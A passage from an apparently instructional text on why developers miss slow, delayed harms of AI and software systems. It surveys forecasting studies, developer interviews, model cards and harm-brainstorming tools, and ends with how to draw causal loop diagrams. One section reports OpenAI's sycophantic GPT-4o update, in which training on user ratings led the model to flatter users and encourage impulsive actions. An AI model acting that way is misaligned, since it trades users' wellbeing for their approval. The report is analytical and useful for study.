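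The scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of the 12 measures. They did significantly better than the lay people on four measures, but a second, Bayesian analysis gave substantial evidence of a difference only for life satisfaction. In November 2020 the organisers held another tournament, in which 120 teams forecast the next six months. This time the scientists beat the three methods on five measures.

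In the first tournament, the scientists predicted too little change on many measures, apparently because they stayed close to the last few months of data. Developers make the same kind of error when they turn a count from launch week into a domain assumption. New data improved the forecasts. Teams in both tournaments forecast the same six months twice, and their average error was about a fifth lower the second time, after they had seen the start of the pandemic.

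Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, though the effect was very small. Teams that used past data did better than those that did not. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament they did not significantly outperform the lay people. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

The first year of a pandemic is hard to forecast, and the scientists were forecasting trends, whereas developers need to forecast the effects of their own system. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested forecasts closer to the kind developers need. They paid or encouraged people in 15 different ways to press two keys as often as they could, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast how well each way would work. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of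 the individual forecasts. Accuracy did not correlate with academic rank, citations, field or experience with similar settings.

The experts' forecasts were closer to the results than non-experts' forecasts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. This is a problem for development teams that ask an expert which of several risks matters most. Pope (2017), in *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*, says the experts did a pretty good job but by several measures did no better than students. A team could at least ask several experts separately and average their answers. However, these experts were predicting an immediate effect on a simple task, with no feedback loop.

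Product teams don't seem to predict even short-run effects well. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke (2017) reported that about a third of Microsoft's experiments with product changes had good results, a third made no difference and a third made things worse. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% had good results. Teams usually test ideas they believe in, so these figures suggest that they are often too optimistic. The figures are an inexact measure of forecasting skill, because the teams did not have to state a forecast and a product that is already good is hard to improve.

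Short-run results can also mislead. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a bug that made Bing show some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A team that relied on these two metrics would have kept the bug, which would eventually have driven users away.

For harms that take years, researchers often have only expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that, without additional measures by organisations and governments, AI systems with dangerous capabilities would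 cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 95% confidence interval (16.9% to 26.4%) describes the precision of that average, not its accuracy. Saeri and colleagues note that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated against real frequencies, and nobody can check them against outcomes before the end of 2030.

### Ignorance, interest and late evidence

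In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton listed five reasons why actions have unexpected consequences. People may not know enough. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they consider nothing else, or their basic values may require the action whatever follows from it. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts, an effect that Perdomo and colleagues study as performative prediction.

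Better experts would help with the first two reasons but would do little about the third and fourth, because a person who could foresee the harm may not want to look for it. A company that earns money from every driver who uses its app has good reason to measure the minutes saved and little reason to count cars on Mill Lane. Merton listed causes but did not measure how often each one operates, so developers can't use his list to work out where most of their misses come from.

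David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet see its harmful effects. By the time they see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can still correct cheaply once the evidence comes in, because he did not expect forecasts to solve the timing problem.

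The dilemma is weaker for software than for a motorway, because developers can change code overnight. It is about as strong for the software's environment, where effects can persist after the code changes. On Mill Lane, the drivers who learned the detour from the app will go on using it after the app stops suggesting it. Similarly, a bank can withdraw a lending rule in a day, but its former borrowers keep their lower credit scores.

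### When expert intuition is reliable

Expert judgement can also be very good. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters and nurses, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced neonatal nurses can meet both conditions when they sense that a baby has an infection, since tests soon show whether they were right, but people who pick shares or predict political events years ahead do not.

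Delayed harm fails the second condition almost by definition, because the feedback comes after many other things have changed. It may also fail the first, when a new system produces behaviour that nobody has seen before. But an expert who is unreliable about a whole loop can still be reliable about one step in it. A pharmacist who turns a patient away may hear within days that the patient paid cash at another pharmacy, but gets no such feedback on how far a region's risk scores drift over three years.

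Past cases can make experts look better at foreseeing delayed effects than they are. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, with several possible outcomes. People who were told that one outcome was the true one rated it as more likely than people who were not told how the event ended, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known. The large investor's staff presumably did not think at 2:32 p.m. that a volume rule without a price limit was an obvious mistake, but hindsight bias can make it seem like one to anyone who reads about the flash crash afterwards.

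A team cannot test its experts' foresight by asking them to explain an old failure. The Forecasting Collaborative similarly argues that people who predict past events are mostly testing their explanations, because they know much else that happened at the time. A fairer test would be to collect written forecasts before launch and compare them with the outcome.

### What to ask experts for

None of these studies tested requirements work, so any advice for elicitation is inferred from games, exercises and forecasts about other things. It seems reasonably safe to infer that experts will show the same weaknesses in requirements work, because they failed at tasks that were easier than predicting a new system's effects over several years. It is less safe to infer that they will show the same strengths, because those depend mostly on the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe.

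Experts and affected people can probably explain how delayed harms arise. Pharmacists and patients know what people do after a refusal, which a developer would struggle to work out from the data. They can also say who is likely to suffer, such as patients in chronic pain or those who live far from a second pharmacy. Good questions may draw out more of this knowledge, but they can't provide feedback that the experts never had.

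Experts can also give plausible ranges, but developers should treat these as wider than stated, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the forecasting tournaments. Even a plausible range can leave the timing uncertain. On Mill Lane, 80 drivers an hour ask for a route at launch, and the requirement fails when more than 140 do. If the town's traffic planner expects requests to grow by between 3% and 15% a month, the requirement could fail as early as the fifth month or as late as the nineteenth.

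Residents could easily name both loops on Mill Lane, word of mouth and congestion, but the size of the harm depends on the traffic level at which congestion stops the growth. The requirement holds if growth stops at 180 cars an hour and fails badly if it stops at 350. That level depends on how many minutes a driver must save to bother with the detour, and drivers who have never used the app may not know that about themselves.

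## What developers look for and what they leave out

If experts foresee slow harms poorly, a requirement may be missing because nobody could have known that the system needed it. It may also be missing because developers could have foreseen the harm but it was nobody's job to look for it, or because someone did foresee it and the people who decide on the launch went ahead anyway. On Mill Lane, the app's developers might never have thought that drivers would tell their colleagues about the detour. They might have thought of it, but had instructions only to cut journey times. Or an engineer might have raised the problem in a meeting and lost the argument.

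The street fills with cars in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Developers who cannot foresee a harm need better methods of analysis or a way to notice the harm early. If nobody has asked developers to look for harms, a manager can assign the task. Better analysis helps little if the company overrules the people who have already found the problem.

### What developers write about risk

Many developers publish their ML models on the website Hugging Face, where they can attach a model card, a document that describes the model and its limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on topics such as risks, limitations or misuse, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. About 85% of the sections contained no information about risk, mostly because developers had left the template's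 instructions in place. Developers named a risk on only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, often in text copied from another card.

In 2022, 17% of model cards had a risk section. Rao and colleagues suspect the share fell because many newer models are adapted from older ones by developers who reuse the original text.

They used a language model to sort the risks into seven categories, and its classifications matched human ones for 84% of a sample of 50. They then compared the results with the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which come from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from news reports.

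Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they mentioned) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). These concerns are sensible, because the two categories account for 27% and 24% of recorded incidents. Developers wrote much less than researchers about four other categories.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
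|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Many slow harms would fall into the last two rows, although a lending rule that lowers a group's credit scores would count as bias. Developers also rarely mention malicious use, which can begin on the day of release, so delay alone may not explain the low figures. Malicious use and slow social harm both depend on how people outside the software behave. Rao and colleagues think this is probably why developers write so little about malicious use.

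Model cards are also limited evidence of whether developers foresee feedback loops, because a card describes one component, often before anyone has decided what to use it for. Someone who uploads a model that predicts missed payments doesn't know whether a bank will use it to refuse loans or to send reminders. Those two uses have different shift functions, so the developer could hardly describe the loop. The untouched templates are clearer evidence. Hugging Face invited developers to describe risks but did not require an answer, and most of those who kept the risk section left it unchanged.

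### Why incident records can't settle who foresees best

The recorded incidents are not necessarily an accurate measure of harm. If they were, researchers would be exaggerating socioeconomic and environmental harms more than fourfold, while developers would be understating them only slightly.

Rao and colleagues reject this reading, because such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace to a cause and are less likely to reach the news. A journalist usually needs an event, a victim and a system to blame. A deepfake video used to cheat someone out of their savings provides all three. On Mill Lane, the traffic passes 200 cars an hour one month, but no single day provides an event to report.

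Suppose that AI systems cause 70 sudden harms and 30 slow ones in a year, and that journalists report half of the sudden harms but only one in twenty of the slow ones. The database would then contain 35 sudden harms and one or two slow ones, so about 4% of the recorded harms would be slow. The true share would be 30%, and the researchers' 18% would be too low. But if journalists reported both kinds equally well, a recorded share of 4% would match the true share, and 18% would be too high. The database doesn't show which case is real.

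The researchers' 18% is the share of entries in their frameworks, so it isn't a forecast either. A framework can list a risk because it is conceivable or serious, even if it is rare. The comparison therefore shows what each group writes about, but not which group would better predict the effects of a particular system.

### Requirements that no team owns

Interviews are a better way to find out whether anyone was responsible for looking for harm. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and their co-authors (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. In 13 of the organisations, developers built the model before anyone had settled what the whole system should achieve, and shaped the product around it later.

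The teams that built models rarely received requirements about anything except accuracy and data security. Only two interviewees from these teams said they had received fairness requirements, and many others said fairness was not yet a concern. Several model teams considered their work done once they had delivered an accurate model, and in several organisations the product team had no plan for testing the complete system. Product teams that supplied the training data often provided a single batch and did not prepare for updates, as if the environment would stay the same. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, meaning data on how a system behaves in use.

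In terms of the five-part description of a feedback loop, one team is responsible for the ML model and another for the decisions based on it, but nobody is responsible for the shift function. This is partly an inference, because Nahar and Lewis report no finding about feedback loops. They did include loops as a prompt in their interview guide, and their codebook lists reasoning about loops among the things that requirements engineers, domain experts, customers and managers should agree on. Their interviews show that no team takes responsibility for the requirements of the whole system. Feedback loops are probably missed for the same reason, because only someone who looks at the whole system can see them.

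More recent interviews suggest that developers look for harms that threaten the product. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their own product and explained the order. They prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, its safe operation or the client's needs. They paid less attention to effects such as job displacement and end users' privacy. They were also reluctant to adopt safeguards that delayed the product, reduced its value or seemed outside their responsibilities.

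Inaccuracy was the most common concern, discussed by 19 of the 35 developers, because an agent's errors accumulate from step to step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step task without an error only about 82% of the time. So these developers could reason about small effects that build up, at least when this happened inside their own software and made the product worse.

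The developers may have given wider harm low priority because looking for it was not part of their job. Lack of imagination explains this less well, because before the interviews they chose their main concerns from a list that included human, social and environmental wellbeing. However, Lee and colleagues studied only one company, and all the participants had already worked on the risks of their agents. Developers elsewhere may think about such risks even less.

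In the survey *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 46% of practitioners considered AI's present impact on society negative and 51% expected its future impact to be negative, compared with 83% and 77% of the public. But a developer can believe that AI harms society without foreseeing what their own system will do, and can believe that their own product is an exception.

### Good intentions and failures of imagination

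Academic researchers often don't look for unintended consequences of their own work. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is an interview study of 20 computer scientists from ten North American institutions. Their research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 described some from their own projects, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

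Most researchers considered consequences only when a grant application, an ethics review or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Some relied on their institutional review board, the committee that checks research on human subjects. American rules bar these boards from reviewing a project's effects on society at large, so a researcher could pass the review without anyone considering those effects.

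The interviewees said they had no method for anticipating consequences and little time to do so because of the pressure to publish. Many also thought their work was too preliminary to do harm, or that good intentions made harm unlikely. People may overstate how much they care about ethics when interviewed about it, so what they said they did is better evidence than what they said was important.

Individual cases from these interviews fit different explanations. One researcher released a demonstration of a language system and did not expect many people to try it, but users produced over a million examples designed to make it fail. Another worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because it was "kind of why they were funding us". A third proposed an idea early in a PhD, but the supervisor rejected it because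 of its possible harmful uses, so there was no incident for a database to record.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, conjecture that "failures of imagination" often keep researchers and practitioners from anticipating harms. They take the phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future that turn out to be too simple.

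The evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that in 2020 required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. In 35 of the accepted papers, some authors thought of harm only as a mass disaster or a setback for a company, and others considered theoretical work exempt. Some left the responsibility to the engineers who would use their method. One group wrote that a failure of its method would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Other authors did better, noting for example that their method might affect people who earn money by labelling data.

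These statements count against the idea that developers would find harms if someone asked, because the conference did ask and many of the answers were poor. But they don't show that the authors had failed to imagine harms. The authors were writing for a conference that was deciding whether to publish their papers, and Boyarskaya and colleagues note that some treated the statement as a sales pitch. One scientist interviewed by Do and colleagues said that researchers describe their impact positively to get funding. An author who had thought of a serious harm would have had the same reason to leave it out. To find out whether authors missed harms or chose not to mention them, someone would have to compare what they write with what they say in private.

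### A chatbot update that users liked

There is an unusually full record of what OpenAI knew before it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users even when this was bad for them. The answers flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

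OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains model updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the sycophantic update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

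An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.6 lower on signals that favour agreeable answers. If one change gives those signals 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If two such changes together give them 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.06. A team that tested each change separately would find no problem. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its account an early assessment.

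Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, with generally favourable results. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. These tests relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, comparisons of answers and how much people used the product. The ratings showed whether users liked an answer, but not whether it was good for them. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B tests partly repeated the error in the training.

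Some of the expert testers, who try each model by hand, said that its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression, so it had to weigh their judgement against the favourable data. It went with the data and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

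OpenAI admitted in its first, shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little thought to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. In its second report, it added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A domain assumption about what people used the chatbot for had therefore become less true while the product was in use. This mattered because flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone asking for a recipe.

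### Which explanation fits the case

By its own account, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. People outside the company also knew of the danger, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Khaleej Times also published. But OpenAI did not foresee that this combination of changes would produce so much sycophancy.

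The missing test fits the explanation that nobody was assigned to look for the harm. OpenAI had a written requirement but no launch check to enforce it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on users with bad intentions, whereas these users only wanted a pleasant answer.

Another possible explanation for the launch is that someone noticed a problem and the company did not heed the warning. Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees quoted in the New York Times article say that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a specific warning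 about sycophancy to weigh against the A/B tests.

The testers' unease looks more decisive in hindsight than it may have been at the time. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had objected to half of those updates, the managers had some reason to trust the data, but if they had almost never objected, the warning deserved much more weight. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. How many good updates this rule would hold back depends on the same unknown rate of false alarms.

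The case was also easier to detect than most delayed harms, because the change was obvious within days to a company with 500 million weekly users. It is harder to tell when slower effects began. In March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Withdrawing the update removed the sudden increase in flattery, but not whatever had been building up before it.

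One well-documented case can't show how often companies ignore warnings. Investigators find no early warning to write about when nobody foresaw the harm, and there is usually no scandal to investigate when a company heeds a warning. Ignored warnings are therefore probably more common among famous failures than among missed requirements in general.

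## Prompting developers to imagine harms

Someone has to think of a harm before they can warn a company about it. Researchers have developed card games, workshops and software that prompt developers to think of more harms before they build a system. These methods could help with what Boyarskaya and colleagues call failures of imagination.

### Cards, wheels and maps

In the card game Judgment Call, players write imaginary reviews of a planned product from the viewpoints of different people it affects. A one-star review might complain about a loss of privacy. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) suggests that card games and checklists may not be enough, because their prompts may be too broad to help people imagine concrete consequences they have never seen.

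Two workshop methods give teams more structure. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tried both with small teams who put sticky notes on a shared digital board.

In a Futures Wheel, the team writes the product in the middle of the board, assumes it has become mainstream, and asks what happens next. An effect goes into the first ring if everyone finds it plausible. The team then asks the same question about each effect to fill a second and a third ring. For the Mill Lane app, the first ring might include drivers saving time, the second drivers telling their colleagues, and the third the street filling with cars. Requiring everyone to agree keeps out silly ideas, but it can also keep out an effect that only one member knows about.

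In Empathy Mapping, the team picks two people whom the product affects, one who is easy to relate to and one who isn't. Team members write down what each person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. After either exercise, they mark the effects as good, bad or neutral, group them, and propose mitigations for the bad ones.

Govers and colleagues tested whether a language-model assistant would improve these workshops. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants, who considered either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half the teams had the assistant, which gave hints, grouped notes and looked up real incidents. For the chatbot, the assisted teams listed 48% more items than the other teams. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report 22% more, although the counts in their results give an increase of 41%.

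These totals include benefits and mitigations as well as risks. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96 for the chatbot and from 42 to 46 for the kidney system. Five raters found the assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and assistance, so one talkative team could account for much of any difference between them.

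Govers and colleagues noticed, when reading their results, that the risks people thought of themselves were more systemic and long-term, while the model's suggestions were mostly about what the AI could or couldn't do. They did not score this difference. If it holds more widely, a team that relies on the model to lengthen its list of risks may add mainly the kinds that a launch test would find anyway.

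### A grid of stakeholders and errors

A workshop covers only what its members happen to raise. AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", works through combinations of stakeholders and errors systematically. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe the steps:

1. The user describes a product, such as a program that screens job applicants, and chooses which errors to consider, such as rejecting a qualified applicant.
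2. A language model lists the stakeholders, including indirect ones such as the applicant's family.
3. The software makes a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each error. For each cell, it writes the beginning of a short story that asks the reader to imagine being that stakeholder.
4. Crowd workers and a language model complete the stories by describing a harm.
5. The developers review the harms, which someone can first sort into categories.

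Buçinca and colleagues asked 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, to describe possible harms from five imaginary products, for hiring, lending, content moderation, monitoring of workplace messages and medical diagnosis. The workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 harms in total. They found similar numbers of unique harms but different types, so the combined set was more varied than either set alone.

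Nine professionals who work on responsible AI then reviewed the results in interviews. They believed they would not have thought of some of the harms and stakeholders on their own, but nobody measured what they would have listed without the tool. They disagreed about whether developers should use AHA! at the start or only to check a list they had already made.

They also warned that the tool replaces the problem of thinking of harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. The experiments produced an average of over 800 harms per product, which would take a developer almost 14 hours to read at one minute each.

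The columns are a bigger problem for feedback loops because they describe problematic behaviour by the AI, such as wrong predictions, while the app's advice on Mill Lane is correct. A team could add a column for "correct advice that more and more people follow", but someone would have to suspect the loop first.

### Warnings while the developer works

Few developers will spend 14 hours on harms unless someone tells them to. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people at Google who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. Six of them had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually considered harms while building applications this way. The paper also presents a tool, designed in response to the interviews, that runs inside the program where developers write the instructions.

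Each time a developer tries out the instructions, Farsight compares them with over 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. A symbol shows how many reports are similar. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most relevant reports and a list of possible uses, each with a harm that a language model has suggested. Another click opens a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to stakeholders and then to harms. The developer can ask the model for more branches and can edit, delete or add harms.

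Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees in three groups of 14. One group used the full tool, another used a version without the tree, and the third used a document that combined Microsoft's guide to modelling harms with a list of harm types. Everyone listed harms of three programs: first an email summariser without help, then a toxic text detector with their group's tool or document, and finally an article summariser without help.

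People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms on the final task than on the first, and those who had used the version without the tree listed 3 more. The group that had used the document listed slightly fewer than before. These tests compared each group only with its own earlier result. In a separate comparison, 28 participants used both the document and one version of Farsight. Their lists were about four harms longer with Farsight than with the document, but the Farsight lists included harms that the language model had written and the participants had only selected.

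Seven raters then judged how likely and how severe the harms were, with three raters for each harm. The average ratings did not change significantly, but the raters barely agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One harm received likelihood scores of 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Ratings this noisy could hide an improvement or a decline, so the study is much better evidence about the number of harms than about their quality.

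A more promising sign for delayed harm was that, after using Farsight, more participants considered harms that follow from other harms or that occur even when the application works as intended. One participant first imagined a toxicity detector wrongly rejecting job applicants, then considered how this would hurt a company's efforts to hire a diverse workforce. Wang and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after they used the tool, so it is unclear whether the habit lasts.

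### Learning from recorded incidents

Farsight looks for incident reports with similar wording, but wording is a crude guide to which past failures could happen again. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that ranks 2,034 recorded incidents by their relevance to a new product. It also mentions two earlier tools with related aims. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, then summarises and sorts them for researchers to browse. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and classifies them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act.

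In RiskLens, a language model, GPT-4o, first describes the product and every incident by the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the group of users. The program then calculates a relevance score for each incident:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't, and s measures how similar their descriptions are. The β values are weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights to match GPT-4o's relevance ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. Sharing a type of technology has the largest weight (1.18), and sharing a way of interacting with the user, such as by voice, has the smallest of the eight (0.49).

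The user sees the five highest-ranked incidents. For each one, a language model describes how something similar might happen with the new product and suggests mitigations. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the texts recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

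Tang and colleagues compared the two programs' recommendations for 50 products, leaving 246 pairs after removing identical ones. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant, without being told which program had chosen it, and picked the one from RiskLens in 212 cases (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also assigned the features and supplied the training ratings, so part of this result may show only that RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

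The researchers also asked 21 people with AI experience to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and nobody else rated the plans, so an hour of thinking about risk without the tool might have had the same effect.

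Participants named considerations that RiskLens ignored, such as vulnerable groups and national law, and Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response. GPT-4o then chose the new version over the simpler program in 91.4% of pairs. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 86.2%, because the judging criteria had also changed.

### Whether the imagined harms came true

None of these evaluations compared the imagined harms with what later happened. The workshops and the tests of AHA! and Farsight used invented products, so there were no real outcomes to compare. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes language models trained on harms from the news, but evaluates their output only for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility.

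Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens on real products from the 20 months after its training data ended. GPT-4o still preferred RiskLens's recommendations in 85.3% of cases. This shows that the ranking also works for newer products by GPT-4o's standards, but not that those products went on to cause similar incidents.

Scoring developers by the number of harms they list can favor those who miss the harm that actually occurs. Suppose one developer of the Mill Lane app lists 12 harms, including distracted drivers and leaked location data, but leaves out traffic on the detour, while another lists only that traffic. The first would score 12 and the second 1, although only the second foresaw the failure.

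Testing predicted harms fairly against outcomes would be difficult. If a team takes a warning seriously and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. A language model's training data may also describe a harm that the model seems to predict, so the model would need to be older than the incidents in the test. Researchers could still take lists that developers made before launch, some with a tool and some without, and check them against the harms that later occurred.

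### What the lists leave out

Recorded incidents can warn developers about failures that recur. Feffer and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot, which learned to repeat hate speech in 2016, and a South Korean company's chatbot, which used offensive language about minorities in 2020. They had students explore the AI Incident Database in class and found that this helped the students understand the scale and severity of AI harms. The students answered questions about who had caused an incident, who had suffered and how it had ended, but not about how long the harm had been building.

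Slow harms seldom become incidents, so a tool that retrieves incidents will seldom find them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans using scenarios based on reported incidents. They left out AI systems' consumption of resources because it doesn't usually show up in a single incident.

Tang and colleagues reply that an incident from another field can still be useful if people ask which conditions made it possible and whether the new product shares them. A bank could learn from opioid scoring by asking whether the applicants it rejects also do something that lowers their next score. But none of the eight original features records whether a system's output changes its later input, so RiskLens would not recommend the opioid case on the basis of this similarity. AHA! and Farsight can suggest harms that no database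 contains, because a language model or crowd worker generates them.

A long list also doesn't show which harm to deal with first, how large it could become or when it would appear. Farsight lets developers rate severity, but even the expert raters could not agree on it. RiskLens scores each risk for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, but urgency means how soon the team should act, not how soon the harm will begin.

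One RiskLens user asked for a timeline from the first failure to the eventual damage. Tang and colleagues added features for how fast and how widely a harm spreads, but these hardly affect the ranking. Their weights are 0.16 and 0.006, compared with 0.84 for the setting in which people use the product. Tang and colleagues suggest that future tools could show timelines that clearly distinguish documented steps from guesses.

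Some Farsight users felt anxious because the tool showed them harms without saying what to do about them. Wang and colleagues say that reducing such harms is still an open research problem, and they later added links to safety guidance. Other users thought of remedies themselves, such as letting people appeal when a toxicity detector removes their posts. Some users also defended the far-fetched suggestions, saying that even a wrong idea helped them think of other uses.

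### From a vague harm to a candidate requirement

Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague a risk for the developers of a chatbot companion. A "sycophantic relationship" with the chatbot was specific enough to suggest remedies, such as interruptions that make users reflect. But it still doesn't say who would suffer, what would change or how long that would take. An invented example shows how a team could add these details:

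- Stakeholder: people who talk to the companion every day.
- Variable: the hours a week they spend with other people.
- Period: the first six months of use.
- Candidate requirement: if daily users spend an average of ten hours a week with other people when they start, the average stays at nine hours or more throughout the first six months.

The period determines whether a test can detect the harm. If the average falls by 15 minutes each month, it is still 9.75 hours after one month, so a short trial would not reveal the harm. The average drops below nine hours in the fifth month and reaches 8.5 by the end of the sixth.

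The team needs to choose the variable just as carefully, because an average can hide harm to a minority of users. If one user in ten stops seeing anyone and the others don't change, the average time spent with other people falls from ten hours to nine, and the system still meets the requirement. The team could add a second condition, for example that no more than 2% of daily users go from regular contact with other people to none.

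The nine hours, the 2% and the six months are only starting points for discussion. Users and their families may consider a smaller loss unacceptable, and psychologists may know that withdrawal usually takes a year to show. The team also has to find out whether the companion caused the change, since people may start using it because they are already losing touch with friends.

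## Drawing chains of effects and feedback loops with stakeholders

The candidate requirement for the chatbot companion names a variable that might fall, but not what would cause or sustain the fall. Lonely users might spend more time with the companion, see less of other people and become lonelier. A causal loop diagram shows such a cycle as variables connected by signed causal links. It comes from system dynamics, a way of modelling feedback that Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s.

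### How to draw a causal loop diagram

1. Choose variables that can rise and fall. For the companion, a team might start with hours spent with it, hours spent with other people, and loneliness.
2. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect and give it a sign. A plus means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, other things being equal. A minus means that it moves in the opposite direction.
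3. Put two short parallel lines across any arrow whose effect takes a long time.
4. Follow the arrows to find every path that returns to its starting point.
5. Count the minus signs on each of these paths. An even number, including zero, means a reinforcing loop, and an odd number means a balancing loop.

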